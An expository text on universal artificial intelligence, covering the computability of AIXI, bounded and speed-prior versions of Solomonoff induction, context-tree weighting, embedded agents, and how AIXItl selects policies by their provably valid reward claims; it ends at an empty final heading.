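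*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI, whichever universal machine is used. The proof depends on an action AIXI has not tried. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. An environment could then run the same program, give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and give reward 1 forever after the first departure. In this environment AIXI would receive no reward, and its estimate of its future reward would converge to zero. But the environment fits the history exactly, so its share of the weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, and departing is always worth at least $w$. Once AIXI's estimate falls below $w$, AIXI has to depart, which contradicts the assumption.

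A weaker goal is limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program produces guesses that eventually settle on the right value, although nobody can tell when they have settled. One of the two obstacles Leike and Hutter found to this for AIXI is that when two actions have exactly the same value, improving estimates may never reveal the tie. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem.

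The other obstacle comes from the missing probability in $\xi$. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite lifetime counts only rewards in histories that never stop. For example, one action might give a reward of 1, after which the environment returns no more percepts. Another might give a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues without further reward. The original definition assigns the second action a higher value. Counting every reward when it arrives gives the first action the higher value and also makes the value easier to approximate.

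In the table, level 1 means computable and level 2 means limit computable. Each higher level requires an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for the level below.

| Agent | Best action | Action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, endless life, original definition | level 4 | level 3 |
| AIXI, endless life, every reward counts | level 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
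| Agent that knows its environment, with no missing probability | level 2 | level 1 |

These are upper limits. On some universal machines, the original definition provably cannot be computed at level 2, even to within $\varepsilon$. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses a modified BayesExp to show that an exploring agent can also be limit computable.

Limit computability does not bound running time. Practical programs inspired by AIXI restrict the environments they consider. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one such program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, with none of the rules built in.

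### When the agent has to predict itself

AIXI's environment programs take its actions as input, so no program loses weight for failing to predict them. The agent is outside the world it models, like somebody playing a video game. A real agent runs on hardware inside its world, so the same laws produce its percepts and its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct correction, "joint AIXI". It applies the ordinary universal prior for sequences to the whole record $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$ and obtains the probability of a percept by conditioning on everything before it. A hypothesis must therefore match the actions as well as the percepts. Each action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it, so the agent's own choice becomes evidence about its environment.

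This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment that returns each action as the reward. The record then has the same form as the earlier sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, and the unnormalised prior can fail on that sequence. For some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct rewards tends to zero. Under ordinary AIXI, the corresponding probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying program is short and receives the actions as input instead of having to generate them.

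Solomonoff's normalisation repairs joint AIXI for all deterministic environments in the class, whatever the actions are. Whether it also works for stochastic environments is an open question. The failure occurs only when the actions are chosen to cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions.

They prefer an agent whose hypotheses may consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. These hypotheses include agents of the same kind, so the agent can now represent its own behaviour. One such oracle is limit computable, so a program with a source of random bits can approximate the agent. The agent's definition, like AIXI's, assumes unlimited computation.

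*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for worlds with several learning agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent together with everything around it. The predictions converge if the true universe is among the hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI does not meet this condition when it faces another AIXI, because it considers only environments that are easier to compute than AIXI itself.

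The preference for short programs then links the agent to others like it. If its program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that length needs about 2,000 bits for them, while a universe with two copies needs little more than 1,000. The universe with copies therefore starts with far more weight, and the agent's actions become evidence about what the other will do. An earlier variant called Self-AIXI, in which the agent is also uncertain about its own policy, can exclude this link by giving policy and environment independent weights.

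The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that an agent thinks it is equally likely to face a copy of itself or a stranger who cooperates half the time, and that it initially considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 75 per cent, so cooperation has an expected value of 2.25. If it defects, that probability is 25 per cent, and defection has an expected value of 2. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's puts the probability at 50 per cent whichever action it takes, so it values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3.

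Meulemans and colleagues defend the first calculation as rational for an agent that is part of its world. Causal decision theory favours the second calculation because it evaluates an action only by its consequences, and choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate.

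## Predictors with limits on length and time

Full Solomonoff induction always includes programs that match the data exactly, because a longer program can store corrections for whatever a shorter one gets wrong. A practical predictor can only consider programs up to some length and run them for a limited time. Under these limits, the choice between deterministic programs and rules that give probabilities as hypotheses matters, though it need not affect the predictions of $M$.

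### When no exact match is left

The 50-bit rule from the earlier example is wrong one time in ten, at places that follow no pattern. An exact program has to store those places, which takes about 0.47 bits per observation. If the predictor considers only deterministic programs of up to 500 bits, the rule leaves 450 bits for exceptions, enough for about 960 observations.

Storing the exceptions more efficiently would not help for long. Over 2,000 observations, the errors can fall in about $2^{938}$ roughly equally likely patterns, but there are fewer than $2^{501}$ programs of 500 bits or less, so almost certainly none of them reproduces the record. The total weight of the exact matches is then zero, and the formula for the next symbol divides zero by zero. A cap of 5,000 bits postpones this failure to about observation 10,550.

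A probabilistic version of the rule avoids this. Suppose this version takes 80 bits, including instructions for estimating its own error rate. Each error lowers its weight, but never to zero, and it is still 80 bits long after a million observations because it doesn't store the errors.

The probabilistic version represents many exact programs that share its instructions but differ in the random bits that follow. A limit on total program length excludes all of these programs once the record is long enough, but they all remain if the limit applies only to the instructions.

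One commenter on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* says that the shortest working hypothesis keeps growing as random bits come in, which would be very bad for any practical approximation. Another replies that this is true of deterministic programs, but that a computable distribution can stay short. The second also suggests making the weights of long programs fall faster than $2^{-\text{length}}$, so that short distributions outweigh programs with the noise written into them. The first objects that the winner might then be a program that itself approximates Solomonoff induction. Such a program needs a limit on its number of steps, so it would predict that the data end when it reaches the limit, and the predictor could learn that this was wrong only afterwards.

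### What a limited mixture can guarantee

The regret bound also holds for a mixture over a limited class. If the class contains an efficient $k$-bit predictor with weight $2^{-k}$, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $k$ bits, which is 80 bits for the rule above.

The true source may be too long or too slow to belong to the class. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a bound for this case. If $\mu$ is the source and $\xi$ the mixture, then

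$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\mu(e)-\xi(e)\big)^2\Big] \le \min_{\rho}\Big\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho} + D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}$$

Here $e$ runs over the possible next percepts, and both probabilities are conditional on the history and the latest action. $D_n$ is the average amount by which the log loss of hypothesis $\rho$ exceeds that of the source over $n$ steps, using natural logarithms. The first term comes from $\rho$'s length, and the second comes from its poor fit to the source.

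Suppose the source makes errors 10 per cent of the time, and the best hypothesis in the class is 80 bits long and predicts a rate of 12 per cent. The first term of the bound is 55, and the second grows by 0.002 per observation, so the bound is about 75 after 10,000 observations and about 2,050 after a million. The total error may grow forever, but the average error stays small because 12 per cent is close to 10. If the mixture predicts badly for a long time, the class contains no good model of the source.

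*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* suggests that good approximate models might come from what it calls coarse-graining. A simple program can sometimes predict a few properties of a complicated one without simulating the rest. In the essay's example, a simple cellular automaton predicts whether regions of a more complicated one will have the same density of black and white cells. The simple automaton cannot reproduce the other's individual cells, so a predictor that required exact matches would reject it.

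### Hutter's limited mixture

Hutter considered a mixture of this kind as a way to make AIXI computable. It contains every probabilistic environment $\rho$ whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho \,:\, \text{length}(\rho) \le l,\ \text{time}(\rho) \le t} 2^{-\text{length}(\rho)}\, \rho(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})$$

This mixture dominates every environment within the limits, and it approaches the full mixture as $l$ and $t$ grow. Hutter thought many tasks, including many classification problems, would fit within reasonable limits. He was less confident about games against skilled opponents and the chemistry of biomolecules, where the environment may be hard to compute.

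An agent that plans with $\xi^{tl}$ needs a computing time per cycle of the order of

$$|\mathcal{A}|^{h}\,|\mathcal{E}|^{h} \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of possible percepts, and $h$ the number of cycles it looks ahead. With ten actions, ten percepts and a look-ahead of five cycles, there are $10^{10}$ possible futures. A cap of only 50 bits multiplies this by about $10^{15}$, before counting the $t$ steps for each program.

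Hutter objected mainly to the agents used for comparison in his guarantee, rather than to the factor $2^l$. These agents know a limited environment and plan by going through every possible future. In chess, his agent is guaranteed to be at least as good as any player that searches all lines of play by brute force in time $t$. Such a player is very poor if $t$ is reasonable, so even an agent that matched it without the factor $2^l$ would be "practically useless", in Hutter's words.

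The comparison also leaves out agents that save time by reusing earlier work, because the agents in Hutter's class compute each action from scratch. He doubted that any practically interesting system works like that. Predicting one bit at a time is less of a problem because it involves no tree of future actions, so the forecast takes hardly longer than computing the probabilities. For acting, Hutter dropped the limited mixture and put the limits on policies instead, which led to AIXItl.

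### Regularities that take too long to compute

A time limit can exclude a hypothesis however short it is. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence but needs $2^n$ steps to compute the $n$th bit, and no quicker method exists. $M$ loses at most 100 bits on the whole sequence. With a limit of a billion steps per bit, the program exceeds the limit at the 30th bit, so the limited mixture doesn't contain it. If no quick program can predict the bits better than chance, the mixture loses at least about one bit per symbol forever.

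Some slow programs have quick equivalents. Hutter mentions the digits of pi, which can be computed by a short, slow program or a longer, quick one. If the slow program were 300 bits long and the quick one 1,000, a predictor limited to quick programs would lose at most 1,000 bits instead of 300, but it would still learn the digits.

A pseudorandom generator runs quickly once its seed is known. A 300-bit generator with a 256-bit seed makes a fast 556-bit program, which Hutter's mixture includes if the length cap is 600 bits. The mixture would therefore learn to predict the output, but only by running every program under the cap, including one for each of the $2^{256}$ seeds. A predictor that has to finish its whole computation in a reasonable time can't do this, so it can't distinguish the output from noise.

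Such a generator could produce the errors of the 50-bit rule. $M$ would eventually predict them, and the rule would then have no exceptions left to store. The time-limited predictor would keep giving them a 10 per cent chance, as if they were truly random. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* considers whether a pseudorandom subroutine might produce the fluctuations we observe on top of simple physical laws. It adds that, for some generators, nobody could prove within any computable time that the pattern was not random.

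### The speed prior

A fixed limit of $t$ steps excludes a program that needs $t+1$ steps but does not penalize one that needs $t$. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior instead lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. He starts from the postulate that all outputs that no method can compute within time $t$ should together have a prior probability at most proportional to $1/t$.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines the speed prior by a random procedure, which starts by tossing a coin until it shows heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, the universal machine gets a limit of $2^i$ steps. Each time the machine reads an input bit, a coin toss determines the bit and the limit is halved. The speed prior of $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$.

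Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this prior, which they call $S_{\text{Fast}}$, has a simple form up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$, with a milder penalty for length:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-2\,\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

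Both sums run over the same minimal programs as the sum for $M$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to write $x$. Doubling the running time lowers the weight as much in $S_{Kt}$ as adding one bit to the program. The three priors can rank the same two programs differently:

| Program | Weight in $M$ | Weight in $S_{Kt}$ | Weight in $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, $2^{40}$ steps | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-60}$ | $2^{-80}$ |
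| 40 bits, $2^{10}$ steps | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-90}$ |

Under both speed priors, a program's speed matters more than its length once the record is long enough. If some program writes the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps, the share of the weight on programs that need $n^3$ steps or more tends to zero as $n$ grows, even if those programs are shorter. Neither prior caps program length, so some program always matches the record exactly.

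The time penalty adds little to the loss on sequences that a program can write quickly. Suppose a 50-bit program writes the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})$ is at least $2^{-50}/n^2$, so the total log loss is at most

$$50 + 2\log_2 n$$

bits. That is 90 bits for a million symbols and 110 for a billion, while $M$ loses at most 50 in either case. A guesser who relies on $S_{Kt}$ makes at most one mistake per bit of this loss.

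For a source that is itself random, Filan and colleagues require that a program can estimate its probabilities in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If somebody who knows the source has an expected loss of $L$ over $n$ steps, a predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ loses at most

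$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

more, where $D_n$ grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$. If $D_n$ were 100 and the informed predictor made 10,000 mistakes, the predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ would make at most 2,200 more.

$S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes program length twice, so the same proof fails for it. A program that exactly reproduces $n$ fair coin tosses must contain about $n$ random bits. $S_{Kt}$, like $M$, halves the program's weight for each of these bits, but $S_{\text{Fast}}$ quarters it, so its log loss is about twice as large as it should be. Filan and colleagues suspect that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has no comparable bound for random sources, but they leave the question open.

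| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a sequence written in polynomial time | at most a multiple of $\log n$ | at most a multiple of $\log n$ |
| Random source with quickly estimated probabilities | open | bound above |
| Time to approximate the prior, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time along a sequence written in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

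No program can approximate either prior on all strings in polynomial time. For $S_{Kt}$, suppose such a program existed. We could use it to write a sequence in which every symbol is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. Writing this sequence would take only polynomial time, so someone guessing with the approximation should make few mistakes on it, but every guess would be wrong, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues note that $M$ and the speed priors can each predict a whole class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class.

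A predictor that runs in polynomial time works for only a narrower class of sources. Filan and colleagues describe one, constructed by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that requires a time limit to be chosen in advance. It predicts sources that stay within the limit, but it can fail on those that need a higher power of $n$. $S_{Kt}$ covers every power without a preset limit, though it takes far longer to compute.

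According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, if our universe was drawn from the speed prior, history has at most a 50 per cent chance of continuing beyond the current phase of the computation, and an infinite future has probability zero. By favouring quick programs, the prior also favours short histories, much as the step limit did in the commenter's objection.

### Matching only the recent past

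Veness and colleagues present MC-AIXI-CTW as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces AIXI's two uncomputable or impractical parts, using a sampling method for planning and a mixture called context-tree weighting for learning.

An exhaustive planner has to consider every series of actions and percepts. With 4 actions, 16 percepts and a look-ahead of ten cycles, there are $64^{10}$ such series, about a billion billion. The sampling method, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a small tree of possible futures. In each round it follows the tree down to its edge, adds a point, plays out one random future from there, and uses the reward to update its estimates along the path it took. It mostly tries actions that have looked good so far, but occasionally tries the others. The environment model updates itself along each imagined future, so the planner can also assign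 value to an action that mainly brings information.

Context-tree weighting comes from a 1995 paper by Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens. It predicts the next bit from what followed the same recent bits, called the context, in the past. For every context up to a chosen depth $D$, the algorithm counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. If it has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones after a context, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives a 1 the probability

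$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

This is Laplace's rule with half an imaginary observation of each symbol instead of a whole one. After three ones and one zero, it gives a probability of 3.5/5, or 70 per cent, that the next symbol is a one.

The algorithm doesn't know how many recent bits matter, so it mixes the possibilities. At each context it gives half the weight to ignoring older bits and half to splitting the context by the next older bit:

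$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{KT}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{(0)}\,P_w^{(1)}$$

$P_{\text{KT}}$ is the probability the estimator gave to all the bits seen after this context. The other two factors are the mixtures for the two longer contexts formed by adding a 0 or a 1 as the next older bit. At depth $D$ contexts are not extended further, so $P_w$ equals $P_{\text{KT}}$.

With a depth of 1, we can work out the forecast for the earlier string 010101010101. The first bit serves only as context. A 1 follows each of the six 0s, and a 0 follows each of the first five 1s.

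| Hypothesis | Counts used | Probability of the eleven bits | Chance of 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the last bit | 5 zeros, 6 ones | 0.00012 | 45.8% |
| Use the last bit | after a 1: 5 zeros, no ones | 0.0555 | 91.7% |

The second hypothesis has 99.8 per cent of the weight, and the mixture assigns a probability of 91.6 per cent to a 0. The three programs in the original example gave it 98.1 per cent. Context-tree weighting gets close to that figure by counting what came after a 1, without using any program that writes 01 forever.

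A tree of depth 5 can divide the contexts in 458,330 ways, and the algorithm mixes all of them while updating only six sets of counts for each new bit. A split cuts a tree's starting weight to a quarter, except at the last level before depth $D$, where it leaves the weight unchanged. Smaller trees therefore mostly start with more weight, as short programs do in $M$. The agent's version includes actions in the context but doesn't predict them.

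This agent treats two histories as similar if their most recent symbols agree, and the longer the agreement, the more counts they share. Only the last $D$ bits affect the context. A match can be approximate in the sense that the distant past can differ completely and the results after each context can be noisy, but within the context it has to be exact. Suppose the next bit copies one that came eleven places earlier, with ten random bits in between. The tree can use the older bit only after splitting on all ten random ones, which leaves 2,048 contexts to learn separately. A short program could encode the single rule "copy the bit eleven places back", and every observation would count as evidence for or against it.

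Context trees are even less able to capture regularities that need computation. If the binary digits of pi behave as they appear to, each context is followed by equally many zeros and ones in the long run, so the forecast stays near one half. The error bound for limited mixtures is consistent with this failure, because no context tree fits pi much better than a fair coin does, so the bound grows with the length of the record.

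In 2011, Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results for an agent in several random and partly hidden environments. Hutter later described how this agent learned to play noughts and crosses, poker and Pacman. Those games show that the agent's model class was rich enough for such tasks. They do not test the universal prior itself, because the agent replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees.

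### Computable approximations can disagree forever

The choice of universal machine changes the total log loss of $M$ by at most a constant, and computable approximations seem to answer the complaint that nobody can use $M$. Neth argues that we cannot rely on both of these defenses of $M$ at once.

His argument starts from a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor $p$ whose probabilities for the possible next bits total 1, there is a sequence in which $p$ gives each bit a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running $p$ and choosing such a bit at each step, so the sequence is computable. The probability that $p$ gives the sequence falls by at least half with each bit, so it is zero for the whole infinite sequence. $M$ gives every computable sequence a positive probability, and the construction shows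 that no computable predictor does.

The construction also applies to Hutter's limited mixture, if we rescale its predictions for passive sequences. A program for the contrary sequence needs only the code for the mixture and the values of $l$ and $t$, so it can be quite short. But the program takes at least as long to run as the mixture, because it has to run the mixture for every bit. The limited predictor therefore fails completely on a simple regularity that takes longer to compute than its hypotheses are allowed.

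Different approximations can fail on different sequences. Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Putnam's construction then gives an endless row of zeros, if we write a 0 whenever the probabilities are tied. A second computable predictor may give probability 1 to every bit being 0. On this sequence the second predictor is always right and the first always gives one half, so their predictions never converge, however much data they share. Neth cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

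The disagreement may come from the choice of universal machine or from the method of approximating its prior. Either can introduce a difference that more data may not remove. We could avoid this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then all of them would miss some computable patterns. Neth concludes that we must either give up guaranteed convergence or accept that Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable and so of no help to real agents.

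One reply is that the approximations are only tools. Somebody might hold the universal prior as their real prior and use a computable method to estimate its probabilities, much as a calculator gives a rounded value for pi. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a person or machine can hold an uncomputable prior, since any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a personal judgement, have less reason to worry because they never expected all reasonable people to agree without shared assumptions about the world.

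The results on speed priors suggest a more modest reply. On any suitable universal machine, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most a logarithmic number of mistakes on a sequence that a program can write in polynomial time. Predictors based on two such machines therefore agree on all but a vanishing fraction of their guesses about such a sequence. This convergence depends on an assumption about running time, the sort of extra assumption Neth says we would have to make.

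Someone unsure which of two computable predictors to use can average them. The average is also computable, and its total log loss is at most one bit more than that of the better predictor. But the average still has a contrary sequence of its own, so it is not universal, and Neth's argument still counts against any claim that a computable method can learn every computable pattern.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

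Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that its next-word predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. They build a program for a text $x$ from the model's weights, a compressed copy of $x$ that the model can decode, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Better predictions make the compressed copy shorter, so the total prior weight of these programs rises towards $M(x)$ from below. But the proof does not show that the gap closes, because it counts only one family of programs. It also leaves out the length of the model's weights by building them into the universal machine. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, and choosing the machine after training hides that length, just as designing a decoder after seeing the data would. The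 result for predictions is close to circular, because after rescaling the formula returns the model's own probabilities, and it would do the same for any other computable predictor. Wan and Mei also test a way of choosing examples for a prompt, and find that examples on which the model is less confident improve its classification of spam, emotions and news. This does not test whether the model's predictions are close to those of $M$. A model with low log loss does compress its data well, but by Putnam's argument it must still fail on some computable sequence that $M$ would learn.

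## How AIXItl replaces matching with proved claims about reward

People usually describe AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, as AIXI with a smaller set of hypotheses. According to a LessWrong entry, it considers only hypotheses of length $l$ that run for less than time $t$, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it the same way on the Alignment Forum. Such an agent would discard every long or slow model of its environment and plan with the rest as AIXI does.

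That description fits an agent that plans with the limited mixture $\xi^{tl}$, which Hutter considered and set aside. He wrote in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) that time-limited versions of the prior suit sequence prediction but fail for the agent. AIXItl applies the limits to policies, the programs that choose actions. Hutter had already drawn this distinction in his first report on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He wrote there that AIXI has to construct short codes for the environment's behaviour, while the bounded agent has to construct short action programs.

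A policy does not have to predict anything, so the history cannot refute it the way one wrong bit refutes an environment program. AIXItl therefore needs another way to tell good policies from bad ones.

### Policies that rate themselves

Suppose some program of $l$ bits can act intelligently using at most $t$ steps per cycle. Nobody knows which program it is, so AIXItl runs all the candidates within these limits and uses the output of the best one. Hutter compares this to monkeys typing until one of them writes Shakespeare. He regards the criterion for choosing the best program as the new part of his construction.

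The ideal score for a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ would be $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, which here means the weighted sum of rewards that AIXI maximises, without division by the total weight of the surviving environments. No program can compute this sum, but a program can approximate it from below by finding environments that reproduce the history and adding their terms. This requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise an environment not yet counted could add a negative term, and the running total could be too high.

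AIXItl leaves this estimate to the policies. In each cycle a policy outputs an action together with a number $w_k$, its claim about the reward it will earn from that cycle on. A policy could output any number, however, so AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overrate themselves. Hutter calls such a policy a valid approximation:

$$\text{VA}(\pi) \iff w_k^\pi(h) \le V_\xi^\pi(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h \text{ before it}$$

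The condition covers even histories that never occur, so one excessive claim on any history disqualifies the policy. Claims may be too low, and a policy that always claims 0 is valid. The value on the right assumes that $\pi$ chooses every action from cycle $k$ until the last cycle that counts.

Some policies are easy to prove valid. For example, a policy might contain a few environment programs, check which of them reproduce the history, and add up the weighted rewards those programs would give for its future actions. Every term it leaves out is zero or positive, so its total cannot be too high. The proof only has to show that the policy does this arithmetic correctly. Hutter also describes policies that check their claimed reward in each cycle and claim 0 whenever they cannot guarantee it.

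### The algorithm

Hutter sets out the procedure in nine steps, which come to the following:

1. Write out every bit string of length $l_P$ and read each one as a possible proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Keep every policy that one of these strings proves valid.
2. Discard policies longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a policy has not produced its claim and action after $t$ steps in a cycle, stop it and enter a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.
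4. In each cycle, give every remaining policy the actual history, including the actions AIXItl took, and let it carry on from its earlier computation.
5. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

AIXItl searches for proofs only once, before its first action. In each cycle it follows the policy with the highest claim, which can change from one cycle to the next. An agent based on the limited mixture would instead choose by a kind of weighted majority, with every model contributing to every decision.

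### One cycle with four policies

The earlier example with two levers and an unreliable lamp shows how this works. After 28 pulls, the tolerant environment, in which the lamp is correct three times in four, had 91 per cent of the weight, and the unrelated environment, in which every pull pays half the time, had 9 per cent. Suppose ten pulls remain and the lamp now points to the right lever. For readability, the table divides all claims and values by the total weight of the two environments.

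| Policy | Next pull | Its claim | Its value | Proof that it is valid | Claim AIXItl uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever the lamp does not point to | left | 10 | 2.73 | none | none |
| Follow the lamp | right | 6.80 | 7.27 | yes | 6.80 |
| Always pull the left lever | left | 4.31 | 4.77 | yes | 4.31 |
| Follow the lamp after a longer calculation | right | 7.27, too late | 7.27 | yes | 0 |

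AIXItl pulls the right lever because 6.80 is the highest claim left. The policy behind this claim counted only the tolerant environment, so the claim is too low by the 0.47 that the unrelated environment would have added. The slow policy counts both environments and would have claimed exactly the right value, but it runs out of time first.

The claim of 10 is false, so there is no proof of it in a sound logic. If AIXItl accepted unproved claims, it would pull the left lever, which has a 27 per cent chance of paying, instead of the right one, which has a 73 per cent chance. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes a similar danger for agents that plan with a learned approximation of a universal mixture. Such an agent favours actions whose results its model overestimates, and the model may be unconstrained on actions that were rare or absent in training.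 Suwandi's bounds therefore depend on how well the training data cover what the agent will later do.

AIXItl's proofs rule out claims above $V_\xi^\pi$ for untried actions as well as familiar ones, but they don't show that $V_\xi^\pi$ is close to the reward the real environment would give. Under a dogmatic prior, the expected reward after any departure from one favoured policy is almost zero, so no valid claim about the value of departing can be high. AIXItl can then remain stuck with that policy, as AIXI does.

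### What has to match, and how closely

The environments inside $V_\xi^\pi$ still have to fit the history exactly. The rigid environment, in which the lamp is always right, stopped fitting at the fourth pull. No policy can use it to support a claim, even though the lamp has been right 21 times out of 28.

The limits $l$ and $t$ do not apply to these environments. Unlike in the limited mixture, a program that would take a billion years to run still counts towards the value if it reproduces the history. A policy may get credit for such a program without running it. In Hutter's example of the slow and quick programs for the digits of pi, a policy that runs only the quick program could include the larger weight of the slow one in its claim if there is a proof that the two give the same output.

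Approximate rules enter the value as probabilistic hypotheses, as in AIXI, each weighted by the probability it assigned to the history. The policy that follows the lamp can therefore calculate the probability of the rewards as $(3/4)^{21} \times (1/4)^7$ without listing the exact programs that make up the tolerant environment. But if its model assigns the history a probability 1,000 times lower than an equally weighted model does, the policy can only support a claim 1,000 times lower for the same predicted reward.

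This can distort the choice between policies, because predicting irrelevant details also raises a policy's claim. Suppose the agent's camera pictures contain speckle unrelated to the levers. One policy follows the lamp and treats the speckle as noise. Another pulls the opposite lever, but its model describes the speckle well enough to save ten bits on the whole record, including the length of the model. That saving multiplies its claim by 1,024, which easily outweighs the first policy's better pulls. The first policy's true value also includes environments with the better model of speckle, but its claim leaves them out. A policy that followed the lamp and used the better model would win, provided it fitted within $l$ and $t$.

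Policies do not have to match the agent's past actions. "Always pull the left lever" would have acted differently from the agent every time the lamp pointed right, but it still competes on equal terms. AIXI can restrict itself to policies that would have taken the same actions, because for any other policy there is one that repeats the agent's actual past actions and then behaves identically to it. Under a length limit, that replacement may be too long, since storing 28 arbitrary pulls can take 28 extra bits. Hutter adds that a policy that would have acted differently in the past may become the best one later. He therefore gives every policy the actual actions as part of its input.

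A claim may be lower than a policy's true value by any amount, but a good policy with a low claim can lose to a worse policy with a higher one. If the policy that follows the lamp could support a claim of only 4, AIXItl would pull the left lever because the claim of 4.31 is higher. AIXItl also never compares a policy's earlier claims with the rewards that followed, so a policy that claimed 6.80 and then earned nothing remains eligible. The poor result affects its later claims only through the history, which now gives less weight to the environments that predicted success.

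### The optimality theorem

To compare agents, Hutter defines one policy as effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle after every history:

$$\pi \succeq^c \pi' \iff w_k^\pi(h) \ge w_k^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } h$$

Hutter proved that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any policy of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$. This holds because every such policy is one of the candidates, and AIXItl always adopts the highest claim among them.

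| | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$ |
| Setup time | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ |
| Time per cycle | $2^l \cdot t$ |

The program is short because it mainly stores the three limits. Setup checks $2^{l_P}$ strings, taking about $l_P^2$ steps for each. With $l = 50$ and $t = 10^6$, one cycle takes about $10^{21}$ steps. Even if proofs of 100 bits were enough, setup would take as long as 11 trillion such cycles. A proof has to mention the policy it is about, and Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, so a realistic setup would take far longer.

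Unlike the limited mixture, AIXItl does not multiply its time per cycle by the number of possible futures, because each policy does its own planning. Policies can also store information from earlier cycles. The theorem's comparison class can therefore include a good chess program that doesn't search every line, provided the program also outputs valid claims.

The word "effectively" matters because the definition compares policies' claims, not their rewards. Suppose one policy has a value of 9 but always claims 2, while another has a value of 5 and always claims 4. The second is effectively more intelligent, although the first would earn more on average. If each of two policies makes the higher claim on some histories, the definition does not rank them.

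AIXItl can also receive less reward than the claim it acted on. Suppose two cycles remain, and policy A claims 8 because its next action prepares for a reward of 8 in the last cycle. AIXItl takes that action. In the last cycle A claims 0, which is still valid, and policy B claims 1, so AIXItl follows B and receives 1. It followed the highest claim in both cycles, consistent with the theorem, but the claim of 8 was for following A in both cycles.

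### The limits Hutter concedes

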